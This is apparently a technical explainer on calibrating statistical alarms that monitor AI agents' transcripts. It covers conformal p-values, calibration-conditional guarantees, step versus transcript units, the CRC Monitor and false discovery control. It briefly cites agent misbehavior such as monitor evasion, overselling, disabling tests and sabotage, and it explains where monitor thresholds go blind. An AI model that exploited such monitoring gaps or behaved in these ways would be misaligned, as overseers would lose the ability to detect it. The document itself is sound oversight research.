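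An alarm can exceed its intended false alarm rate even if each transcript, taken alone, has the same distribution. Suppose each user's transcripts all score very close to a level typical of that user. An overseer picks two ordinary users at random, calibrates on 99 transcripts from the first, and then tests one from the second. With probability one half, the second user's level is higher, so the new transcript outranks all 99 and gets p = 0.01. An alarm set to 1% therefore goes off half the time.

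Calibrating on one transcript per user, or more generally one score per independent unit, fixes this. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026), which uses conformal methods to predict answers from a model's hidden states, takes only one query per problem within each calibration group. If a monitor scores every step but the overseer counts alarms per transcript, the transcript's score can be its highest step score.

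### Why a benign transcript rarely gets a small p-value

Put the n calibration scores and the score of a new benign transcript in one list, and suppose for now that no two are equal. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to be the highest, the second-highest, and so on down to the lowest. Each of these n + 1 ranks therefore has probability 1/(n + 1). If the new score has rank r from the top, then r − 1 calibration scores are larger, so

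p = (1 + (r − 1)) / (n + 1) = r / (n + 1).

The alarm goes off when r/(n + 1) ≤ α, which means r ≤ α(n + 1). At most α(n + 1) ranks satisfy this, and each has probability 1/(n + 1), so the probability of an alarm is at most α. For example, with n = 99 and α = 5%, the alarm goes off for ranks 1 to 5 out of 100, so the probability of an alarm is exactly 5%.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new transcript itself. Without it, a new transcript with the highest of 100 scores would get p = 0. This would happen to one in 100 benign transcripts, when it should never happen to any.

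The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't depend on what the score measures or how benign scores are distributed. Benign scores could follow a bell curve, have a few enormous values or fall into two separate clumps. Taking the logarithm of every score (if all are positive) would not change any p-value, because it preserves their order.

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) shows why this is useful. It is a system for checking three AI agents that run a simulated electricity grid. One agent forecasts demand and renewable output, one estimates voltages, and one, a small language model, decides how to use storage and when to cut back renewable generation. The agents pass numerical claims to each other, and a verifier gives each claim a score that should be high if the claim is wrong by more than a set tolerance. Bahi and Masrur trained the verifier on synthetic errors but calibrated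 it only on clean claims.

At times with no injected errors, conformal alarms set to false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% went off for 1.17%, 5.07% and 9.96% of clean claims. An alarm based on a threshold on the verifier's own estimated probability, with a nominal rate of 5%, went off for 0.00%, and a conventional grid check that assumes normally distributed noise went off for 0.9%. An overseer willing to accept a 5% false-alarm rate could have lowered the threshold in either case and perhaps caught more errors.

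The guarantee holds even for a useless score, such as random noise. Bahi and Masrur calibrated several detectors in the same way. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per claim, both their verifier and Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector, had actual rates of about 5%. But with false alarms allowed on 1% of messages, the verifier caught 81% of the messages with errors and Isolation Forest caught 49%.

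### The smallest possible p-value

However strange a transcript is, p can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). In the example with 99 calibration transcripts, a new transcript that scores 9.2 beats them all and gets p = 0.01. One that scores 9,000 also gets p = 0.01. An alarm at level α can therefore go off only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, which means

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

An alarm with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand needs at least 999 calibration transcripts, and one with a rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999. With fewer, the threshold is effectively infinite, so the alarm never goes off. It stays within the false alarm limit but detects no misbehavior.

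*SwarmReconGuard* (2026) illustrates the limit. It looks for groups of agents that scout a system together while each one looks harmless. It was calibrated on 299 benign streams of web requests, using the highest score within each stream. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/300, and an alarm set at any lower level could never go off. At a level of 1%, the alarm goes off when a new stream scores above the third-highest calibration score.

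Using the minimum number of calibration transcripts also makes the threshold fragile. With 999 transcripts and α = 0.1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so one bizarre transcript or unnoticed case of misbehavior can raise it far above the other scores. With 9,999 transcripts, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, so one such transcript moves it by at most one rank.

An overseer with few transcripts could instead fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and use its tail to estimate very small p-values. These estimates depend on the assumed shape of the tail, where the overseer has almost no data. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a software package that offers this option, but they warn that it has no guarantee for a finite number of transcripts. The package also has methods that fit the score several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, so that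 every benign transcript can be used for both fitting and calibration. This makes smaller p-values possible, but the guarantees are weaker than with separate fitting and calibration sets.

### Tied scores

Ties are common when a language model rates transcripts on a coarse scale. The formula counts a tied calibration score as if it were larger, which can only raise p. The guarantee therefore still holds, but the alarm may go off less often than the overseer intended.

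Suppose again that, of 999 calibration transcripts, five have suspicion ratings above 80 and 30 have ratings of exactly 80. A new transcript rated 80 gets p = (1 + 35)/1,000 = 0.036, so an alarm set to 1% goes off only for ratings above 80, and its actual false-alarm rate is about 0.5%. The most extreme case in *GridAnchor* was a detector that treated every deviation within the tolerance as zero, which gave most clean claims a score of exactly zero. At a nominal 5%, the alarm went off for 0.0% of clean claims from error-free time steps.

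Kuchibhotla breaks ties by adding a tiny random number to every score. The new transcript is then equally likely to land in any of the 31 places among the transcripts rated 80, so its p-value is between 0.006 and 0.036. Five of those places give a p-value of at most 0.01, so the alarm goes off with probability 5/31, or about 16%. This raises the overall false-alarm rate to exactly 1%. But two identical transcripts can get different results, which may be hard to explain to a reviewer.

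*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives a smoothed p-value that uses randomness slightly differently. If G calibration scores are larger than the new one and E are equal to it, then

p = (G + τ(E + 1)) / (n + 1),

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. For a benign transcript, this p-value is exactly uniform between 0 and 1. It can even fall below 1/(n + 1), but this doesn't add any information. With 99 calibration transcripts and α = 0.1%, the alarm would go off only when a new transcript had the highest score and τ was at most 0.1. The overseer would be ignoring nine out of ten record scores at random.

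### Keeping the calibration set out of the fitting

If the overseer fits the score on the calibration transcripts, those transcripts will tend to look more normal than new ones. Suppose the score is the distance to the most similar transcript in a set of benign transcripts that includes the calibration set. Every calibration transcript then scores zero, because it is at distance zero from itself. Any new transcript that isn't an exact copy of one in the set scores higher than all the calibration transcripts, so it gets the smallest possible p-value. With 99 calibration transcripts and α = 1%, the alarm goes off for every such transcript.

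Less obvious versions of this mistake can also do harm. Kuchibhotla considers subtracting an average from every score. The scores remain exchangeable if the average comes from separate data, or if it includes the new score along with all the others. They are no longer exchangeable if the average includes every score except the new one, because the new score is the only one that didn't influence the average. An overseer who tries twenty layers of a model and keeps the one with the neatest calibration scores is also fitting to the calibration set. They should choose the layer using the fitting part of the data.

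Including the new transcript in the fitting preserves the guarantee if the method treats all transcripts alike, but the overseer then has to repeat the fitting and scoring for every new transcript. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which applies conformal anomaly detection to language-model agents, avoids this repetition by using a separate calibration set.

The scoring function also has to stay fixed after training. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that this isn't the case for five detectors in a popular software library, including COPOD and ECOD. The resulting p-values are invalid even if the overseer splits the data correctly.

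Near-copies can cause the same problem. If an agent did the same task twice and one transcript went into each part, the calibration transcript would look familiar in a way that new work would not. The overseer should therefore keep all transcripts of a task in the same part. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors that read agents' activations, splits its data this way. One official test set shared some cases with the training data, so the study gives no guarantee for the results on the full set and reports a separate check on unseen cases.

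### Separate calibration for each kind of task

An overall false-alarm rate of 1% can hide large differences between kinds of work. Suppose 90% of an agent's benign transcripts are coding and 10% are web browsing, and browsing gets higher scores because web pages are so varied. An alarm that goes off for 10% of the browsing transcripts and none of the coding transcripts has an overall false-alarm rate of 1%. People who review browsing get too many false alarms, and the threshold may be so high for coding that only extreme misbehavior reaches it.

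Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, makes the same point with a hypothetical predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both groups could object to calling this a 5% error rate. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019) describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which the error rate was close to the intended 5% overall but 11.7% for the digit 5.

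The solution is to calibrate each class of task separately. For a new transcript in class c, the overseer counts only calibration transcripts from that class:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores in class c that are at least as large) / (n_c + 1),

where n_c is the number of calibration transcripts in the class. The earlier proof then applies within each class. Researchers call this Mondrian calibration, after the painter Piet Mondrian, who divided his canvases into rectangles. The overseer has to be able to tell which class a transcript belongs to when it arrives, without knowing whether it is benign.

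*GridAnchor* has six classes: forecasts of demand, forecasts of renewable output, voltage estimates, storage settings, cutbacks of renewable generation, and the language model's statements about what its decisions will do. Bahi and Masrur compared separate calibration with a single pooled set, using one training run, a nominal rate of 5% and clean claims from time steps without injected errors:

| Calibration | False-alarm rate, all six classes together | Lowest class | Highest class |
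| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pooled set | 5.0% | 0.6% | 26.0% |
| Six separate sets | 5.0% | 4.8% | 7.7% |

The pooled alarm's overall rate was on target, but its rates differed between classes. Calibrating each class separately removed most of these differences, though one class still had a rate of 7.7%. That could be due to bad luck in the calibration set, or the test days may have differed from the calibration days.

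Separate classes did not help with claims made close to an error. Among clean claims from the same time step as a false one, the false-alarm rate was 16.74%. The errors affected how the verifier scored the claims around them, so these clean claims were not exchangeable with claims from error-free steps. Similarly, if an overseer raises alarms on single steps of a transcript, harmless steps next to a harmful one may set off the alarm more often than the calibration suggests. The extra alarms could help the overseer notice the incident, but they make it harder to find the step that caused it.

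Each class needs enough calibration data of its own. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), which presents a method for deciding when a robot should hold back from acting, needs at least 19 cases per task for a 5% guarantee. It used 375 cases across ten tasks, or about 38 per task. For a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, an alarm with ten classes would need 9,990 calibration transcripts, or 999 per class.

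Thresholds for small classes also vary a lot from one sample to the next. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), whose groups have between 32 and 355 members, moves each group's threshold part of the way toward the pooled one, with larger shifts for smaller groups. This makes the thresholds more stable but gives up the exact guarantee for each group.

An overseer also can't keep dividing the work into smaller classes until every transcript has its own guarantee. A transcript in a class by itself has no calibration transcripts, so p = (1 + 0)/(0 + 1) = 1 and the alarm can't go off. Vovk proves a similar result for prediction. A method that must meet its error rate separately for every possible input usually has to give answers too vague to be useful, unless the same inputs recur.

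Separate calibration also doesn't help when behavior changes within a class. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated four language models separately on their first-round answers, then tested them in conditions where models tend to conform to others. Llama's prediction sets contained the right answer only about 72% of the time, instead of the intended 90%.

### What a small p-value means

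A p-value of 0.03 means that a benign transcript exchangeable with the calibration set would have at most a 3% chance of getting a p-value of 0.03 or less. It does not mean that the transcript has a 3% chance of being benign. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists this mistake first in its guide to common misinterpretations and explains that a p-value can't be the probability of a hypothesis because its calculation assumes that the hypothesis is true. *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* calls the mistake the inverse fallacy.

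The chance that a flagged transcript is benign also depends on how common misbehavior is and how much of it the alarm catches. In the earlier example with 10 misbehaving transcripts among 10,010, 100 of the 106 alarms were false, so a flagged transcript had a 94% chance of being benign. With 2,500 misbehaving transcripts instead of 10, and the same false-alarm rate and recall, there would be about 1,600 alarms, and a flagged transcript would have a 6% chance of being benign. The calibration set and the p-value of any particular transcript could be the same in both cases.

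When p is small, either a benign transcript happened to rank high or the transcript isn't exchangeable with the calibration set. Misbehavior could break exchangeability, but so could a new kind of user or a software update. A large p-value doesn't show that a transcript is benign, because misbehavior that looks routine may rank in the middle and get p = 0.5.

The guarantee covers one new transcript at a time. An overseer who checks 10,000 benign transcripts at α = 1% should expect up to about 100 false alarms, and one who monitors transcripts indefinitely will almost certainly get at least one. The false alarm probability in the guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for the overseer's actual set may be higher or lower.

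## What the false-alarm guarantee promises

Conformal p-values come with a marginal guarantee, which means it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. But an overseer draws one calibration set and may apply the resulting threshold to millions of transcripts. If that set happens to contain too few strange transcripts, the threshold will be too low, and reviewers will get too many false alarms until someone recalibrates.

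A calibration-conditional guarantee limits this risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, the overseer draws a calibration set whose threshold has a true false-alarm rate of at most α. Vovk defined such a guarantee for conformal prediction. Bates and colleagues explain how it differs from a marginal guarantee by imagining many practitioners, each with their own data. If the practitioners have a marginal guarantee of 1%, their false-alarm rates average at most 1%, but nearly half of them can have rates above 1%. A calibration-conditional guarantee with α = 1% and δ = 5% limits each practitioner's chance of exceeding 1% to at most 5%.

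### How far off one calibration set can be

Suppose the transcripts are independent draws from one source and no two scores are equal. For each calibration transcript, let Uᵢ be the share of all benign transcripts, including future ones, that would score higher. The overseer can't observe Uᵢ, but it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because a random benign transcript has a 1% chance of being in the top 1%, a 2% chance of being in the top 2%, and so on. If the threshold is the k-th highest calibration score, the true false-alarm rate is the k-th smallest of U₁, …, Uₙ. This follows a Beta distribution:

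true false-alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with k = (n + 1)α, rounded down.

The rate is above some value x exactly when fewer than k of the n calibration transcripts came from the top x of benign scores. So

P(true rate > x) = P(Bin(n, x) ≤ k − 1),

where Bin(n, x) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability x. As before, only the ranks of the scores matter. If scores can tie, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that the Beta distribution becomes a bound, and the alarm may go off less often than it predicts.

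With n = 999 and α = 1%, k is 10 and the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. Its average is exactly 1%, as the marginal guarantee requires. But about 46% of overseers would have a true rate above 1%, and about one in twenty would have a rate above roughly 1.6%. On 100,000 benign transcripts a month, a 1.6% rate produces about 1,600 false alarms instead of 1,000.

The table shows how this range narrows as the calibration set grows, for a target of 1%.

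| Calibration transcripts | Threshold | One overseer in twenty is below | One overseer in twenty is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | Highest score | 0.05% | 2.98% |
| 999 | 10th-highest | 0.54% | 1.57% |
| 9,999 | 100th-highest | 0.84% | 1.17% |
| 99,999 | 1,000th-highest | 0.95% | 1.05% |

The relative spread of the false-alarm rate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of calibration scores near or above the threshold. An overseer who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 1% therefore needs ten times as many transcripts for the same relative precision.

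Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated the problem with a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets and chose the lowest threshold in each that put at most 5% of the benign observations above it. Only about half of these thresholds had an actual false-alarm rate below 5%. Cross-validation, in which they split the benign data into five parts and averaged the false-alarm rates measured on each, did no better.

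### A guarantee for the calibration set one has

To get a calibration-conditional guarantee, the overseer has to raise the threshold. If they need only one threshold and choose α in advance, they can use the largest k for which

P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k − 1) ≤ δ.

With 1,000 benign transcripts, α = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives k = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest. The average false-alarm rate is then about 0.5%. The overseer forgoes half of the permitted false alarms to guard against an unlucky calibration set.

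This lowers recall too. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed and misbehavior raises the score by three standard deviations. An alarm with a false-alarm rate of 1% then catches 75% of the misbehavior, while one with a rate of 0.5% catches 66%.

A threshold chosen this way comes with a guarantee for one value of α. But an overseer may want to give reviewers p-values and let them decide later how small is small enough. Bates and colleagues construct p-values for this purpose. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, their p-values satisfy

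P(p(X) ≤ t | calibration set) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1,

where X is a new benign transcript. They start from the ordinary conformal p-value, which is always i/(n + 1) for some whole number i. They then find numbers b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is at most bᵢ for every i at once. The new p-value is bᵢ. This works because the i-th smallest number has the same distribution as the true false-alarm rate of a threshold at the i-th highest score, so bᵢ is an upper bound on that rate.

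For n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.0377. It would be about 0.0315 if the overseer needed the bound only at this one rank, so slightly more than half of the increase comes from guarding against an unlucky sample of benign examples, and the rest from covering every rank. The smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046, so an alarm set to 0.1% could go off with the ordinary p-values but not with the adjusted ones.

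How the overseer chooses the numbers bᵢ matters a lot for small p-values. The well-known Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality adds the same amount, √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), at every rank. Here that is about 0.04, so an alarm set to 1% could never go off. Yu uses this inequality to bound the false-alarm rate of the detector for tampered images, but targets a rate of 10%, where a few extra percentage points matter less. With 1,000 clean examples, a 1% target and 95% confidence, the inequality would guarantee only a rate of at most 5.3%.

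Bates and colleagues measured how much the stronger guarantee reduces recall on standard datasets for outlier detection, with δ = 10%. Average recall fell from 68% to 61% for credit card fraud and from 42% to 10% for handwritten digits, but stayed at 98% on the Shuttle dataset. Their procedure limits the share of alarms that are false, so the losses would differ for an alarm with a fixed threshold. Recall falls a lot when outliers score just above the threshold, but only a little when they score far above everything else.

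### The smallest calibration set that can certify a threshold

The strictest threshold an overseer can take from m calibration scores is the highest one. Its true false-alarm rate is above α only if none of the m transcripts came from the top α of benign scores. Each transcript misses the top α with probability 1 − α, so for independent transcripts, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − α)ᵐ. The overseer needs this to be at most δ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that log(1 − α) is negative, gives

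m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α).

With fewer transcripts, even the highest score isn't a safe enough threshold. In this case, *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), a paper on stopping AI agents that are likely to fail, sets the threshold to infinity, so the alarm never goes off.

| Target false-alarm rate | Minimum for a marginal guarantee | Minimum for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
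| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

So 95% confidence takes about three times as many benign transcripts as a marginal guarantee. The confidence applies to the draw of the calibration set. An overseer with 299 transcripts has a 5% chance of getting a threshold whose false-alarm rate is above 1%, but only about a 0.2% chance that the rate is above 2%.

Nuclear engineers call the same calculation Wilks' formula. They run a computer simulation of a reactor 59 times with varied inputs and take the highest result. They can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible outcomes are below it. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) examines how far such limits overshoot when the results follow a normal distribution. A limit based on more runs and a lower-ranked result has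 the same guarantee but is usually closer to the true value.

The same applies to an alarm. The table below combines their average limits for a 1% rate at 95% confidence with the earlier example, in which misbehavior raises the score by three standard deviations. The recall figures are for an alarm whose threshold equals the average limit.

| Benign transcripts | Threshold | Average limit, in standard deviations | Recall at that limit |
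| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 | Highest score | 2.87 | 55% |
| 473 | 2nd-highest | 2.72 | 61% |
| 913 | 5th-highest | 2.58 | 66% |
| No limit on data | True 1% point | 2.33 | 75% |

An overseer with 299 transcripts can therefore certify the alarm, but would catch noticeably more misbehavior with 913. For safety analyses with a 95% target, Hallee and Metzroth recommend doing 153 runs and using the fourth-highest result, although 59 runs would be enough for the guarantee.

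An overseer who sets several thresholds also needs more data for each. With ten kinds of task and 95% confidence for each, the chance that at least one threshold has too high a false-alarm rate can be as much as 40% if the calibration sets are independent. To be 95% confident about all ten at once, the overseer can use δ = 0.5% for each. The minimum for a 1% rate is then 528 transcripts per kind of task, or 5,280 in all. Monthly recalibration has the same effect, because each new calibration set could produce a threshold with too high a rate.

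### Why repeated runs of one task don't count

These minimums count independent units. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that exchangeability alone is enough for the marginal guarantee but not for the calibration-conditional one. An overseer is most likely to go wrong here by counting repeated runs of the same task as independent units.

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 benign transcripts from 100 tasks that the agent ran ten times each. Runs of the same task get almost the same score. The overseer treats the transcripts as independent and uses the fifth-highest score as the threshold, expecting 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. But the ten highest scores all come from one task, so the threshold is in effect the highest of 100 independent scores. The chance that the false-alarm rate on new tasks exceeds 1% is therefore 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, instead of 5%.

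The overseer has to collect more tasks. Running each of these 100 tasks a hundred times instead of ten would measure their scores more precisely, but it wouldn't show how unusual the next task might be. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, the monitor set no threshold because it had only 23 independent benign units for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate.

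Real runs of the same task are usually somewhere between identical and independent, and it is hard to say how many independent transcripts they are equivalent to. The overseer can avoid this problem by taking one transcript per task or by combining all runs of a task into one unit. Combining them is better if reviewers will handle those runs together.

### Steps, transcripts and tasks

A false-alarm rate is a share of alarm units, and overseers have to choose the unit for which they count one alarm, such as a step or a transcript. A monitor may score every step of an agent's work, while a reviewer who gets an alarm has to read the whole transcript. If overseers calibrate on single steps, the false-alarm rate per transcript can be much higher than the rate they chose.

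Suppose each benign step has a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, and a transcript has ten steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one of them sets off the alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%.

If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a benign transcript of twenty steps has a 64% chance of at least one. Agents often take far more steps. At 1% per step, a transcript of 200 independent steps has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

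Steps in one transcript are rarely independent, since an odd request can make all of them look odd. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per step, the rate over ten steps can therefore be anywhere from 5%, if the same transcripts set off the alarm at every step, to 50%, if no transcript sets it off more than once. The overseer can't tell from the per-step rate where in this range their alarm is.

The overseer could divide the target false-alarm rate by the number of steps, using 0.5% per step for a target of 5% over ten steps. This keeps the false-alarm rate per transcript at or below 5% however the steps depend on each other. But if the false alarms tend to occur in the same transcripts, the actual rate could be as low as 0.5%, and the alarm would miss misbehavior that it could have caught. The overseer also has to know the maximum number of steps in advance.

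A better solution is to calibrate on the highest step score in each transcript:

M = max(S₁, S₂, …, S_T),

where T is the number of steps. A transcript whose steps score 2, 7 and 3 has M = 7. Some step passes the threshold exactly when M does, so an overseer who controls how often M passes it also controls how often a transcript sets off the alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues use this method and prove the calibration-conditional guarantee for it. They don't need to assume anything about how the steps in a transcript depend on each other. The alarm can still go off in the middle of a task, as soon as one step passes the threshold.

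The calibration set then contains one number per transcript, its highest step score. With 299 benign transcripts of 50 steps each, an overseer has 14,950 step scores but only 299 maximums. To certify a rate of 1% per transcript at 95% confidence, they have to use the highest step score in the whole set as the threshold. If they had treated the steps as separate units and aimed at 1%, about 150 step scores would have been above the threshold.

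In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) count false alarms per run. Their monitor warns when an agent is about to fail a task, and they set its threshold on successful runs so that at most 10% of such runs should ever set off an alarm. On four benchmarks, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs on average. They note that the 10% limit holds only in expectation, so it is a marginal guarantee.

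A successful run can still break rules, however. When Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs of a simulated retail agent against five rules, they found violations in 21. An overseer who wants to detect rule-breaking should remove runs with violations from the calibration set.

Calibrating on maximums also leaves long tasks with a higher false-alarm rate than short ones. Suppose half of the benign transcripts have 10 independent steps and half have 100, and the alarm goes off for 5% of transcripts overall. Then it goes off for about 0.9% of the short transcripts and 9.1% of the long ones. Calibrating separately for each length would fix this, but the final length isn't available to a monitor that runs during the task. The overseer could instead calibrate by expected length, or raise the threshold at later steps.

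The right unit for the false-alarm rate depends on who handles the alarm and when. If a system retries a failed task up to ten times and a reviewer looks at the task once, the unit is the task with all its attempts, and the overseer should take the maximum score over every step of every attempt. A rate calibrated on single attempts would understate the rate per task, just as a rate per step understates the rate per transcript.

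### The CRC Monitor

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas in a simple monitor for language models. The newsletter article *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* calls it the CRC Monitor, after conformal risk control, the method that sets its threshold. A separate model, the verifier, reads the output so far and estimates the probability that it is safe. The alarm goes off at the first step where this score is below the threshold λ. Depending on the use, a step can be a token, a reasoning step or one reply in a conversation.

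To set the threshold, Schirmer and colleagues need a label for each whole sequence, safe or unsafe, but no labels for single steps. The false-alarm limit uses only the safe sequences. Let n be their number in the calibration set, and let k(λ) be how many of them have at least one step below λ. For a limit ε on the false-alarm rate, the monitor uses the largest λ for which

(k(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

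With 999 safe sequences and a limit of 1%, k(λ) can be at most 9. This is the conformal p-value rule applied to the lowest score in each sequence. It limits the per-sequence false-alarm rate, averaged over possible calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a version with a calibration-conditional guarantee, which set a stricter threshold and caught fewer unsafe sequences.

An overseer with only benign transcripts could use either version. E-valuator is harder to use because it needs labelled failures to learn its score, which estimates at each step how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. Its method for setting a threshold needs only successful runs, so an overseer could still use that method with a different score.

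The simpler CRC Monitor did about as well as E-valuator in most tests. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, with false alarms limited to 20%, both caught about 80% of the wrong solutions when a small model, Mistral-7B, worked on mathematics problems. In conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, the CRC Monitor caught 32% of the harmful ones and E-valuator caught 54%, but the CRC Monitor raised its alarms earlier, after about 26% of the conversation on average instead of 55%.

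Recall depended heavily on the verifier. On a dataset that the verifier had been specially trained for, the CRC Monitor caught almost all harmful outputs at the same 20% limit. For the mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier with a score that takes almost no extra computation, the lowest probability that Mistral-7B had given to any token in the step. At a limit of about 30%, recall fell from over 90% to around 50%, although the false-alarm guarantee was the same for both scores.

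Schirmer and colleagues can also limit missed detections instead of false alarms, but this requires unsafe examples. If m(λ) is the number of unsafe calibration sequences that never fall below λ, and n₀ is the number of unsafe sequences, they choose the smallest λ for which

(m(λ) + 1) / (n₀ + 1) ≤ ε.

To guarantee a missed-detection rate of at most 10%, an overseer needs at least nine unsafe sequences for calibration. The guarantee covers only new unsafe sequences that are exchangeable with the ones used for calibration. With no unsafe sequences, the overseer can't guarantee any limit below 100%, whatever the threshold.

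## Many transcripts at once: false discoveries and the cost of review

An overseer can get exactly the false-alarm rate they asked for and still have far more alarms than reviewers can read. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts a day and misbehave in one of every 10,000. Its alarm has a 1% false-alarm rate and 45% recall. The 999,900 benign transcripts produce about 10,000 false alarms, and the 100 misbehaving ones produce 45 real alarms, so only about one alarm in 223 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, one day's alarms take 837 hours, a full day's work for about 105 people. Each of them would see a real case once every two or three days, and might well have stopped reading closely by then.

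The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate π, which is the share of all transcripts that contain misbehavior. With false-alarm rate α and recall r,

share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)α).

The table shows the same alarm at four base rates. Two come from the coding sessions Zhang studied, and the last is the rate at which Anthropic found break-ins in its own transcripts.

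| Base rate | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per real catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9% (severe monitor evasion, public coding sessions) | 47% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% (severe overselling, Transluce's own sessions) | 4.3% | 22 |
| 0.01% (the example above) | 0.45% | 222 |
| One in 120 million (break-ins) | 0.00004% | 2.7 million |

The company could raise the threshold, but it would then miss almost all of the misbehavior it now catches. If benign scores are normally distributed and misbehavior raises the score by 2.2 standard deviations, recall is 45% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, as in the example. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would have to raise the threshold to about five standard deviations above the benign mean. The alarm would then go off about once every two days and catch 0.2% of the misbehavior.

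### The false discovery rate

Reviewers care about the share of flagged transcripts that are benign. Let V be the number of benign transcripts that an alarm flags in a batch, and R the total number it flags. The false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, where V/R counts as zero when R is zero. In the example, 99.6% of the flagged transcripts are benign, although the false-alarm rate is only 1%.

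The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure in 1995 that keeps the false discovery rate at or below a chosen level q. For a batch of m transcripts, it works like this:

1. Compute a p-value for each transcript, here its conformal p-value.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₘ.
3. Compare each pₖ with its own cutoff, qk/m.
4. Find the largest k for which pₖ ≤ qk/m.
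5. Flag the k transcripts with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no p-value meets its cutoff.

Here is a batch of ten transcripts with q = 10%:

| k | p-value | Cutoff | At or below the cutoff? | Flagged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
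| 6 | 0.210 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.07 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.520 | 0.08 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.740 | 0.09 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.930 | 0.10 | No | No |

The largest k whose p-value meets its cutoff is 5, so the procedure flags the first five transcripts. That includes the third, even though its p-value is above its own cutoff.

The cutoffs come from an estimate of the share of flags that are false alarms. If the overseer flags every transcript with a p-value of at most t, they should expect at most mt false alarms. If this flags k transcripts, the share that are false alarms is at most about mt/k. Setting t = pₖ and requiring mt/k ≤ q gives the rule in step 4. In the example, the estimate for k = 5 is 10 × 0.047/5, or 9.4%.

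Whether a transcript sets off the alarm depends partly on the p-values of the other transcripts. If the first four transcripts had been unremarkable, the fifth would not have set off the alarm, because its p-value of 0.047 would have been above the cutoff of 0.01. The guarantee applies to the alarms as a whole, not to each kind of alarm. If 90 alarms correctly report agents switching off tests and 10 report sabotage, all 10 sabotage alarms could be false and the overall share of false alarms would still be only 10%.

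### Many p-values from one calibration set

Benjamini and Hochberg first proved their result for independent p-values. Conformal p-values from the same calibration set aren't independent, because an unlucky set makes all of them too small at once.

The p-values of new benign transcripts are correlated when they are computed from the same calibration transcripts. With one calibration transcript, a new benign transcript gets p = 1/2 if it scores higher than the calibration transcript and p = 1 if it scores lower, each with probability 1/2. If the p-values of two new benign transcripts were independent, both would be 1/2 with probability 1/4. The actual probability is 1/3, because both are 1/2 exactly when the calibration transcript has the lowest of the three scores. The correlation between the two p-values is also 1/3. Bates and colleagues prove that with n calibration transcripts the correlation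 is 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.001 for n = 999.

Bates and colleagues also prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still works with these p-values. They show that the p-values are always positively dependent, meaning that a higher p-value for one benign transcript never makes low p-values for the others more likely. The procedure had already been proved to control the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence. Roughly, a shared calibration set makes false alarms come in bunches, but the proportion of a batch's alarms that are false can't exceed 100%, however many arrive at once.

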